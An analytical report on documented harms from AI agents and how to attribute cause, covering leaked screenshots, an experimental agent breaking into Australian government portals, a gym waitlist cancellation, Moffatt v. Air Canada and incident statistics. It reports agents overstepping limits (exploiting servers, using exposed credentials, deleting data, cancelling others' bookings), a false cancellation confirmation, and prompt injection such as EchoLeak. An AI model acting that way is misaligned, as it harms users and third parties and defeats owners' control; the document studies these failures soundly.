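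The Japanese report *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (Mynavi News, 2026) lists the steps that led to the leaks. A developer asks an agent to fix part of an application and show reviewers how the screen looked before and after. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a pull request, so the agent tries to put them in a private repository under the developer's personal account. Either the upload fails or the reviewers can't open the images. The agent then creates a public repository, which makes the images visible to everyone, not just the reviewers.

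The agent completes the task, and the developer may never notice how it did so. Wang, Alam and colleagues classify the case as "unchecked authority", meaning an agent did roughly what its user wanted but took a high-impact step that a human process would have held for approval.

The victims include people far removed from the developer. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent that was checking a billing screen published billing records for a utility company. At a financial services firm, another agent exposed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes both cases and a third, at a software vendor where publishing screenshots became standard practice. Within a week, more than a dozen of the vendor's agents had saved the method as a skill (instructions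 that agents can reuse), and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Some showed features weeks or months from release.

A company that checks only its own repositories will miss most of these cases, because 93% involved repositories under employees' own usernames. It also has to check the accounts of current and former employees. Some images do not appear in a repository's ordinary file list, and a text-only scanner will not detect a customer's name in an image.

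Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent found that it could not attach screenshots from the private repository and created a public one. Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt the incident, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol three times each, and neither agent published the screenshots. The results are compatible, since the models and set-ups differed and three runs can easily miss an occasional mistake, but they suggest that agents don't always respond to the missing feature by publishing screenshots.

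Glow sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It hasn't published how it found or counted the images, and, as Mynavi News points out, it hasn't said whether outsiders downloaded any. Whether they did matters most for the mildest cases. A picture of an unreleased button that no outsider opened is closer to a near miss, but publishing a customer's billing records breaches that customer's confidentiality even if nobody opens them.

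On 1 September, GitHub added a command-line option for attaching files to pull requests, which coding agents can use. This removes the obstacle that led agents to look for another route, at least for customers whose version of GitHub supports it, but it doesn't affect the images already online.

### The Australian health portals

Disclosure makes up a fairly small share of the known real-world harm caused by agents. In the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 10 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm were mainly disclosures, compared with 32 losses of data. Disclosure is more common in researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak. In the best-documented real case, an agent opened a government's files rather than publishing its owner's.

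In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI says it expected the model to use published statistics.

The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the country's public health insurance, run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. In its first notice to the agency, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, "without a private account or password".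 The notice is among the documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI's later review found activity at other government sites. The table lists the cases from the company's statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), and a fifth from TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*.

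| Site | How the agents got the material | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | Instructions sent through the public interface | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the agent also wrote files |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Credentials that its public mapping tool supplies to browsers | Configuration, operational jobs and logs, website metadata |
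| Victorian Department of Health | An exposed access key | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Outside browsing and download services, and direct queries for chart data; attempts to bypass access controls failed | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |
| New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service | Crafted queries to a fire-history service | Details of the database's structure that were not meant to be public |

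These cases differ in seriousness. Downloading public statistics harms nobody, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. The Medicare case is much clearer, because the agent ran commands on a server it had no permission to control.

OpenAI's two accounts of that case conflict on whether the model accessed credentials. In its notice of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence of such access, but its statement published on 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. In both, OpenAI denied that the model accessed patients' records. The Australian government also believed that the agent had accessed no personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reported no evidence of a broader compromise of the network. But the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, so outsiders depend heavily on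 OpenAI's records to know what the agent read.

Albanese announced the breach and an investigation in late September. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and objected to OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI emailed an address meant for public tip-offs. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

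OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had used the websites in unauthorised ways. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was then still reviewing the breach and considering whether Australian law had been broken.

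Whose sign-in the agent used affects what others can learn from the case. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt it, they gave the agent a browser with a saved sign-in to the restricted area. Five current models used that sign-in in 14 of 15 sessions. This is good evidence that agents will use access left open to them, but it does not show how often they would exploit a server flaw, which is what OpenAI describes. Removing saved passwords would not have protected the Medicare portal from such an attack.

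### An email the owner would have approved

Suppose a client emails to ask whether the signed contract arrived, and the inbox agent replies that it did and thanks the client. The user later finds the reply in the sent folder. It is accurate and polite, and the user would have approved it if asked.

Published schemes classify an unapproved email differently. Under the OECD definition, it is an incident only if it harmed somebody. Wang, Alam and colleagues also require harm, but the program that scores their customer-support simulations counts unsolicited mail as a harm. Zhang and Jiang consider acting without a necessary confirmation to be a harm to the owner in itself.

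The term "incident" is more useful when reserved for unapproved emails that cause some harm beyond denying the user the chance to say no. Losing that chance is arguably a harm in itself, because the email carries the user's name. But if that alone counted as an incident, an agent with broad permissions could produce dozens a day that nobody would want to investigate. When an unapproved email causes no further harm, investigators can ask whether it was a near miss.

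Whether the email counts as a near miss depends on what the user had permitted. If the user had told the agent to send nothing without asking, it is a near miss. The email did no damage only because its content was harmless, and the same failure could have sent the client a wrong price. If the user had allowed the agent to answer routine mail, the email is neither an incident nor a near miss, since the agent does not need new permission for each message of that kind.

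"Tidy my inbox" falls between the two. The user never mentioned sending mail, and replying to clients isn't a normal part of tidying. Near miss is probably the better label here too. The user's later approval doesn't change this, because they gave it after seeing that the email had turned out well.

The owner's approval also doesn't settle whether the recipient was harmed. The AI Village emails were meant kindly and served a goal the organisers had set, yet several recipients objected. On a strict reading of the OECD definition, even one upsetting email could be an incident. Hundreds of unwanted emails are more likely to count as one, because together they took up many people's time. The client who asked about the contract, by contrast, got the answer they wanted.

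## Promises, payments and cancellations made in someone's name

Suppose the inbox agent's reply to the client had also accepted a lower price. The client would now expect a discount, and the user might not find out until the client paid less than the invoice. The agent would have caused this harm without losing any data or revealing a secret.

An agent acting in someone's name can cause harm by changing what people owe one another, or what they believe they owe. It can make a commitment by accepting a client's price, break one by cancelling the meeting at which the client was going to sign, or misstate one by telling the client that the contract allows 60 days for payment when it allows 30. It can also make payments, and may pay the same invoice twice. Often nobody notices the harm until someone relies on the commitment, for instance by turning up for a flight on which they no longer have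 a seat.

Misstated terms, broken commitments, new commitments and payments need different remedies. A misstated term does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a quick correction may be enough. Restoring a broken commitment or getting out of a new one usually takes the other party's cooperation. Payments are the easiest of the four to trace because they have an amount and a recipient.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

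Legal discussion usually starts with a small claim about a misstated policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply linked to a page about the policy.

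British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard the dispute, and Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. The link did not excuse Air Canada either, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

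Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so Moffatt received roughly the refund the chatbot had described.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada has little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision leaves open whether such terms could protect a company.

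As far as the decision shows, the chatbot had no tools and could only answer questions, not change a booking. The harm came from Moffatt acting on a wrong answer, so the case fits better as a misstatement than in Zhang and Jiang's category of unauthorised autonomy.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, the coding tool later involved in the PocketOS deletion, noticed that it logged them out when they switched devices. One customer wrote to support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Cofounder Michael Truell corrected the statement on Reddit.

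Cursor's bot denied a right that customers had, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had described one that they did not have. Some Cursor customers apparently cancelled their subscriptions as a result. Fortune and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* both mention reported cancellations but give no number, and eWeek writes only that some users threatened to cancel. The loss to the company is therefore unknown. Customers who left could presumably subscribe again, but those who don't read Reddit may not have learned that the policy was false.

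Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain that customers believed the bot because its answer came through the company's own support channel, so they took it for an official statement. The bot's human name probably made it more convincing.

### Payments in the wrong amount and purchases nobody approved

An agent managing a cryptocurrency wallet mistakenly transferred about $441,000 in tokens. Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute the error to a token amount in the wrong unit. Wallet software often stores amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, much as a bank might store $5 as 500 cents. If a token divides into a million units, the software stores 50 tokens as 50,000,000. An agent that confuses the two figures can send a million times too much if the wallet holds enough.

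The network accepts such a transfer as valid, and usually no bank can reverse it, so recovery depends on the recipient. The dollar figure values the tokens at the quoted price, but the owner might not have been able to sell that many at that price.

When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the incident, none of the five current models in their main test repeated the mistake, though a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did. The current models' results are encouraging, but the test was too small to rule out an error rate of one in ten, which would be far too high for an agent in charge of that much money.

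Unapproved purchases are usually much smaller. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen on Instacart for about $31 and charged his card. They point out that an agent that could only report what it found would have given him a list.

Losses from an agent's purchases and discounts can also accumulate. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business run by a Claude agent persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock. The agent also bought a live fish, and the business went broke. Because the agent had authority to set prices and buy goods, a check for unauthorised transactions might have found none.

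Someone who never used an agent can also end up with a commitment in their name. Amazon created listings for independent retailers from their public websites without telling them, and some listings showed prices or stock that did not match the retailer's own site. Shoppers could not tell that the retailer hadn't written the listing, so they had reason to expect the retailer to honour the price.

Payment companies have begun to address the problem Sharma and colleagues describe, that a bank cannot tell what amount the user approved. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports a real booking in which the customer approved the flight and fare, and Mastercard linked that approval to the payment, which would not have gone ahead if the details had not matched. Such a check would probably have stopped the egg purchase, but it would not stop an agent from cancelling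 a booking, because a cancellation doesn't require a payment.

### Cancelled bookings

There are few well-documented cases of agents cancelling bookings. Two from 2026 are described in reasonable detail, but both descriptions rely heavily on the user's account.

The waitlist removal that Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe happened at a gym in April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*. Andrew Bird, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, used an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular classes. The agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place as a test, which moved him up to third.

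The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent explaining, when Bird asked, why it could not undo the removal. The booking software checked whether users were acting for themselves when they booked or joined a waitlist, but not when they cancelled. Nobody seems to have told the stranger, who would have had to rejoin at the end of the list.

Accounts differ on whether the agent acted before or after Bird's question. The ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both place the removal after the question, but The Next Web writes that the agent had already done it unprompted. The order affects how far the request explains the harm. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, and this argument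 is much weaker if the removal came first.

The evidence for the case is also limited. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), issued advice about it but based its summary on the ABC's report. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* adds that Bird has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview. The booking software's maker would not discuss the matter, so the main evidence that the cancellation went through is the agent's own messages.

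In the other case, from August, a passenger had booked a return trip between New York and Los Angeles with air miles. She asked Delta Concierge, the airline's AI assistant, to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. The assistant told her that the flight home was still booked. But View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* describes a refund record she posted, which lists both flights and a refund of all 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes. She wrote that customer service could not help and that a one-way replacement would cost almost twice as much.

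Delta has confirmed that the assistant can now cancel flights, but has not confirmed what happened in this case. View from the Wing guesses that the assistant, or the system behind it, cancelled the whole ticket, and that the assistant then told the passenger it had done what she asked. An airline may treat a return trip as a single ticket, so dropping one flight means reissuing the ticket at a new price. If the guess is right, the passenger lost a flight she wanted to keep, and the false confirmation gave her no reason to look for another seat while cheaper ones might still have been available.

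### Whether an agent's act binds its principal

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal. A contract the agent signs with that authority generally binds the principal. A software agent is not a person, so it is less clear when its actions have the same effect.

*Moffatt* does not settle this, because Rivers decided the case on the ground that the airline gave careless information, not on contract or agency. The reasoning makes it hard for a company to disown what its chatbot tells customers. But the airline had to pay because Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. A customer who saw the same answer but never booked a flight would have had no loss to claim.

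When the user's inbox agent accepted a lower price, the message came from the user's own address, so the client had good reason to think the user had agreed. The user can reply that nobody authorised the agent to negotiate. A tribunal couldn't settle the dispute simply by following *Moffatt*, which concerned a wrong statement about an existing policy, not a new promise.

Compensation for outsiders is also uncertain. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom the ABC interviewed about the gym case, called this an "unknown area of liability in Australia". Software can't be liable, so Delaney listed four other candidates: the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Liability would depend on what the user had authorised, what risks people could reasonably have foreseen, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

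An investigator can't resolve these legal questions but can preserve the facts they depend on, mainly what the user told the agent it could do and what the other party saw before relying on it. Records of what the other party saw are easy to lose. For example, the Reddit post that eWeek used as its source for the Cursor bot's email is already gone.

### Why so few cases are on record

Of the 199 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues considered eligible for rebuilding, 67 involved coding agents, ten involved payments or trading, and five involved customer-facing agents. The last two numbers may be low partly because people use agents less for those tasks, but there is good reason to think that harm to bookings and agreements is also underreported.

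The person harmed may not know that an agent was involved. The gym member would have seen only that their place was gone, and could have blamed the gym or their own memory. The service may not know either, because a cancellation made with valid credentials looks like a customer changing their mind. If the user notices, the loss is often small enough to settle with a refund or an apology. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that failures caught inside organisations, or never noticed, rarely reach the public databases they used.

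The people in the known cases were also unusually well placed to get attention. One was a journalist, another worked in the AI industry, and the third was a frequent flyer whose post a travel blog picked up. Someone without that reach would probably complain about an unwanted dozen eggs only to the shop.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from making bookings for customers. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* quotes its warning about "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". The airline may have had unpublished complaints in mind, but it also had a commercial motive. JetBlue's president said airlines were partly worried that AI intermediaries would eventually want to be paid for bookings, and United's chief executive confirmed this. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how often agents make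 such mistakes.

### A rebooking that goes wrong

The following example is invented, but the task is realistic. AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* describes tools that watch for price drops on a booked flight so the traveller can cancel and rebook. It also warns that a fare can expire while an agent is still working.

A user has a refundable $620 ticket for a morning flight to their sister's graduation, and a $40 train ticket from the airport valid on only one train. The user's AI agent finds a seat on the same flight for $540. To save $80, it cancels the original booking and then tries to buy the cheaper seat. By then other customers have bought the last seats. The only remaining flight that day costs $890 and lands after the ceremony. The user takes it and buys another $40 train ticket.

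| What changed | Amount | Can it be put right? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the original ticket | $620 | Reversible: the airline refunds it in full |
| Extra cost of the later flight | $890 − $620 = $270 | Not reversible, but money can compensate for it |
| Unused train ticket | $40 | Not reversible, but money can compensate for it |
| Missing the ceremony | No price | Neither |

The user's financial loss is $270 + $40 = $310 compared with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Rivers similarly asked where Moffatt would have stood without the misleading answer. Compared with a successful rebooking, the loss also includes the missed saving of $80, for a total of $390. An investigator should state which comparison they are using, because a user seeking compensation may prefer the larger number.

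The cancellation could be reversed for a short time, until someone else bought the seat. After that, the airline could only offer money or a later flight. It may see no reason to pay, since it received a valid cancellation and refunded the ticket as promised. Any compensation would then have to come from whoever supplied the agent, and the user might not get any.

Most of this harm came from the order of two tool calls. If the airline allows both bookings at once, the agent should buy the $540 ticket before cancelling the refundable one. If the cheap fare had disappeared, the purchase would have failed, and the user would still have had a seat on the morning flight.

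## What it takes to say that the model caused the harm

In the rebooking example, the agent cancelled a good ticket before it had secured another, and the user missed the graduation. Most people would say that the agent caused this. That statement combines four claims, which an investigator can check separately:

1. Somebody suffered harm.
2. The agent took the action that led to it.
3. No person made an informed decision between the action and the harm.
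4. Without the action, the harm would not have happened.

All four are true of the rebooking. In real cases, at least one is often false or unproven, and investigators can then justify only a weaker claim, such as that the agent gave bad advice or could have caused harm. Blaming the model takes a further step, because an agent also includes a harness, which may have shaped the action.

### Harm that occurred and harm that could occur

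An agent can make a serious mistake without harming anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. It counts an event as realised harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence. If someone shows that an attack would work but nobody is harmed, the registry counts the event as a demonstrated capability, even if the test took place on a live product.

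The Replit deletion counts as realised harm, because Lemkin lost real data and had to recover it by hand. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025, counts as a demonstration. The victim did not have to click on anything, because Copilot retrieved the email while handling a request from the user. The title of a paper about EchoLeak describes it as a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer, so we can say only that Copilot could leak data in this way.

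The way an event became public is a good guide to whether harm occurred, as the registry's totals show.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers gave a demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows contain five exceptions. In one demonstration, the attack code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented. A report about Copilot's cache counts as realised harm because the cache had returned working credentials and the contents of private repositories.

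### The part the AI system played

Even when harm certainly occurred, the agent may not have taken the harmful action itself. Kumar and colleagues assign each record one of four causal roles. The examples in the table apply these roles to the inbox agent.

| Causal role | Example | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | The agent deletes the contract | 380 | 124 (33%) |
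| The AI system was the target | A thief steals the agent's token and reads the mail | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the output | The agent wrongly calls the contract a duplicate, and the user deletes it | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| The AI system only gave a response | A tester gets the agent to describe how it would delete the contract | 2 | 0 |

In 107 of the 487 records, the agent did not take the harmful action. The share of records with actual harm is highest where a person acted on the output, probably because few people report bad advice that did no damage.

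The roles are sometimes hard to assign. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of their labels as debatable. Their totals imply that they had doubts about 17% of the records in which they decided that the agent had acted (65 records) and 45% of the rest (48 of 107). The real disagreement could be larger, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

Under the original labels, 33% of the records in the "agent acted" group involved realised harm. Moving contested records into or out of the group to change that share as much as possible lowered it to 27% or raised it to 42%. This range reflects only the doubt about who acted. It does not measure how often agents cause harm, because the registry covers only disclosed events.

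### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server and that several hundred days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 so that editors could re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage.

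The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed. A press officer blamed a technical fault, and TV4 at first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, but added that most production companies now use AI. She said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

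The first version spread anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's finding but still opened by saying the agent had deleted months of work. It also suggested that the agent's job may have included managing files, although nobody had reported what the agent was for. Four days later, Priestley (2026) put the denial in the headline, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident reports against more detailed sources, and this report was one of only two that the sources contradicted.

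TV4's finding is better evidence than Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, because TV4 could question Mastiff directly. But "human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the wrong folder, or that an employee gave some program more access than it needed. Priestley says the finding rules out any AI involvement, but Lindqvist's earlier statement denied only that an agent had acted on its own. A server log showing which account and program deleted the files could settle the question. Until someone publishes one, the case should not be counted as harm caused by an agent.

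### When a person decides in between

Suppose the inbox agent proposes deleting 40 messages, and the user reads the list, sees the contract on it and approves. The agent deletes the messages, but the user knew what would happen and could have refused, so it would be misleading to say that the agent caused the loss.

A person's involvement affects whether the model counts as the cause of the harm only if the person understood the likely effect and had a real choice. Someone who approves a long command without being able to see what it will delete has not made an informed decision about the deletion. Someone who switched on automatic approval last month made a general decision in advance and did not decide on the specific action. Kumar and colleagues apply a similar rule to attacks like EchoLeak. They record that the agent acted if the system makes the harmful request without a human choice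 in between.

In a harder case at Meta in March 2026, an AI agent gave wrong advice in a forum post and a person acted on it. KultureGeek's *The Challenge*, a French article about the Swedish case, describes the result as a security incident that the agent caused by giving a wrong instruction, which leaves out the person who followed it. The registry's third role, in which a person acts on the output, fits better.

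How much responsibility shifts to that person depends on what they knew. If they checked the advice, saw the risk and went ahead, the agent's error is a minor part of the explanation. If the advice looked sound and they had no reason to doubt it, their decision was uninformed, and the error explains most of what happened. *Moffatt* gives some support to this second conclusion, since the tribunal held that a customer could reasonably rely on an airline's chatbot. But a company might expect its staff to check technical advice more carefully than an airline expects a passenger to check its refund policy.

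The Meta case is easier to assess as two events. First, the agent published a post, and whether it had permission to do so is a question about the agent alone. The security incident came later and required a person to act. It is therefore safer to say that the agent's advice contributed to the incident than that the agent caused it. The event can still count as an AI incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly.

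Attackers raise a different problem because they usually decide before the agent acts. After a successful prompt injection, data can leak without anyone else making a decision. All four claims can be true of the agent even though the attacker deserves the blame. An agent's owner can also intend harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude such incidents from their main analysis, reasoning that an agent doing what its malicious owner wants has made no harmful decision of its own.

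Whether the model caused the harm is hard to judge consistently. Wang, Alam and colleagues had two language models from different vendors answer six questions about every incident. They measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest (0.88) on what kind of attacker was involved, if any, and lowest (0.65) on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm.

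### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose the company's mail server was going to erase all messages older than a year on the night the agent deleted the contract. The agent did delete it, but the user would have lost it a few hours later anyway. An investigator therefore has to find out both what the agent did and what else was about to happen.

More often, several things were all necessary for the harm to occur. Ezell and colleagues borrow an approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error through the conditions in the cockpit to supervision and company policy. In their version for agents, system factors make an agent prone to a failure, contextual factors trigger it, and a cognitive error is the visible mistake closest to the harm.

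| Kind of factor | What it might be for the lost contract |
|---|---|
| System | The harness shortens the conversation and drops the instruction about clients |
| Contextual | "Tidy my inbox" is vague, and the delete tool bypasses the trash |
| Cognitive error | The agent reads the client's name but does not connect it with the word "clients" |

In this example, the contract might have survived if any one of these factors had been different. A vague task would have mattered less if the instruction about clients had still been in the prompt, and a wrong deletion would have mattered less if the message had gone to the trash.

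Even a developer, with full access to the model and its training records, can struggle to separate such factors. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show how much an outsider can learn from public information. The system factor was that Copilot's harness caught neither the malicious text coming in nor the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or that it recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two errors would call for different changes to the model, but an investigator would need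 Microsoft's internal records to tell which one occurred. The model's written reasoning would help, although it does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

The framework is good for identifying possible causes, but it can't show that any of them was necessary. To test that, investigators have to rebuild the incident under controlled conditions, remove the suspected factor, and see whether the harm still occurs.

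### Which of several causes to name

A serious objection to blaming the model is that other conditions were as necessary to the harm as the agent's decision. The agent at PocketOS could delete the database only because it had a token with far too much authority and Railway did not delay deletions made through its API. Anyone who blames the agent therefore has to explain why they name it rather than Crane, who stored the token, or Railway, which carried out the deletion immediately.

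The objection is logically correct, because if an event needed three things, removing any one of them would have prevented it. But people who ask for the cause usually want to act on the answer, and the most useful cause to name depends on what they want to do.

| Purpose | What to look for | Answer for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a repeat | A condition that someone can change reliably and at low cost | Immediate deletion through the API; tokens with too much authority |
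| Finding a liable party | Who had a duty to prevent the harm, and what they could have foreseen | Uncertain; candidates include PocketOS, Railway and Cursor |
| Judging the model | Whether the model chose badly, given what it could see | It used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume nobody had asked it to delete |

These answers are compatible. The model made a bad choice, and Railway was still right to add a 48-hour delay, which would have made that choice harmless. Similarly, when a factor fits two of their categories, as a badly specified goal in training does, Ezell and colleagues recommend using whichever category best points to a remedy.

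The purpose of an investigation doesn't change what caused the harm. An investigator who wants a fix may concentrate on the token, but the agent may still have played a part.

The broad credential was necessary for the deletion, while a missing backup only prevents recovery. If Mastiff's backup had worked, the television season would still have been deleted, but Mastiff could have restored it and the editors would not have had to start again.

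One argument for naming the agent as the cause is that only its action was new. The token had been in the file for some time without doing any damage, and then the agent used it. People often reason this way about accidents, blaming a dropped match rather than the dry grass. The argument is weaker when a company runs agents thousands of times a week, because an occasional bad choice is then predictable and the company can be expected to plan for it.

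To judge the model, an investigator also has to choose what to compare its action with. "Without the action" could mean that the agent did nothing, that a careful engineer did the task, or that another model did it in the same harness. If most models would have made the same mistake, the conditions the model worked under probably explain more than anything specific to the model. Its choice would still be a bad one, but the mistake would be a poor reason to switch models.

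### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the press disagreed about the cause of the December 2025 outage linked to the coding agent Kiro. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite both sides. PC Gamer reported claims that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", along with Amazon's reply that "misconfigured access controls" were to blame. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, and published its response under the title *AI coding bot didn't take down AWS, Amazon confirms*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

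Both explanations can be true, because an agent may decide to delete an environment using access that nobody should have given it. Amazon's version identifies a problem that can be fixed, since correcting the access controls would probably have prevented the outage. The press version describes what the agent did with its access.

"User error" would clear the agent only if an engineer had knowingly approved the deletion, or if the outage would have happened without Kiro. A mistake in the access settings doesn't establish either, because it came before the agent's action and could not delete anything by itself. Amazon also makes Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on its customers' or engineers' settings. The best description is that the agent took a destructive action and the access controls failed to stop it.

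In both the Kiro and Swedish disputes, a company responded to a story about an AI agent by blaming people. TV4 denied that an agent had deleted the files at all, which investigators could check in a log. Amazon's dispute is largely about which of two necessary conditions should be called the cause, so even a complete log might not resolve it.

### Root causes in 72 real-world incidents

The same choice affects statistics about causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues confirmed 244 of their 253 reports, 76 of them after correcting a detail such as a date or a model name. They kept the 199 cases that they could rebuild without training a model and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Only 29 of these rely on news coverage alone. The harm occurred in the real world in 72 of them, and most of the others are demonstrations by researchers or events in AI companies' own tests.

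Each incident gets one root cause. Where a report names several, the rule is to take the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how DataTalks.Club lost its database. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent ran a command that took down the club's live systems. Under the rule, the root cause is "wrong target", although an investigator could reasonably blame the access that let work on a website reach those systems.

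The table shows the most common root causes in the 72 real-world incidents, with the totals for all 199. It also includes untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Real-world incidents (72) | All incidents (199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | 25 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a major step that a human process would have held for approval | 21 | 27 |
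| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task to reach its goal | 10 | 27 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 | 8 |
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text planted in something it read | 2 | 82 |

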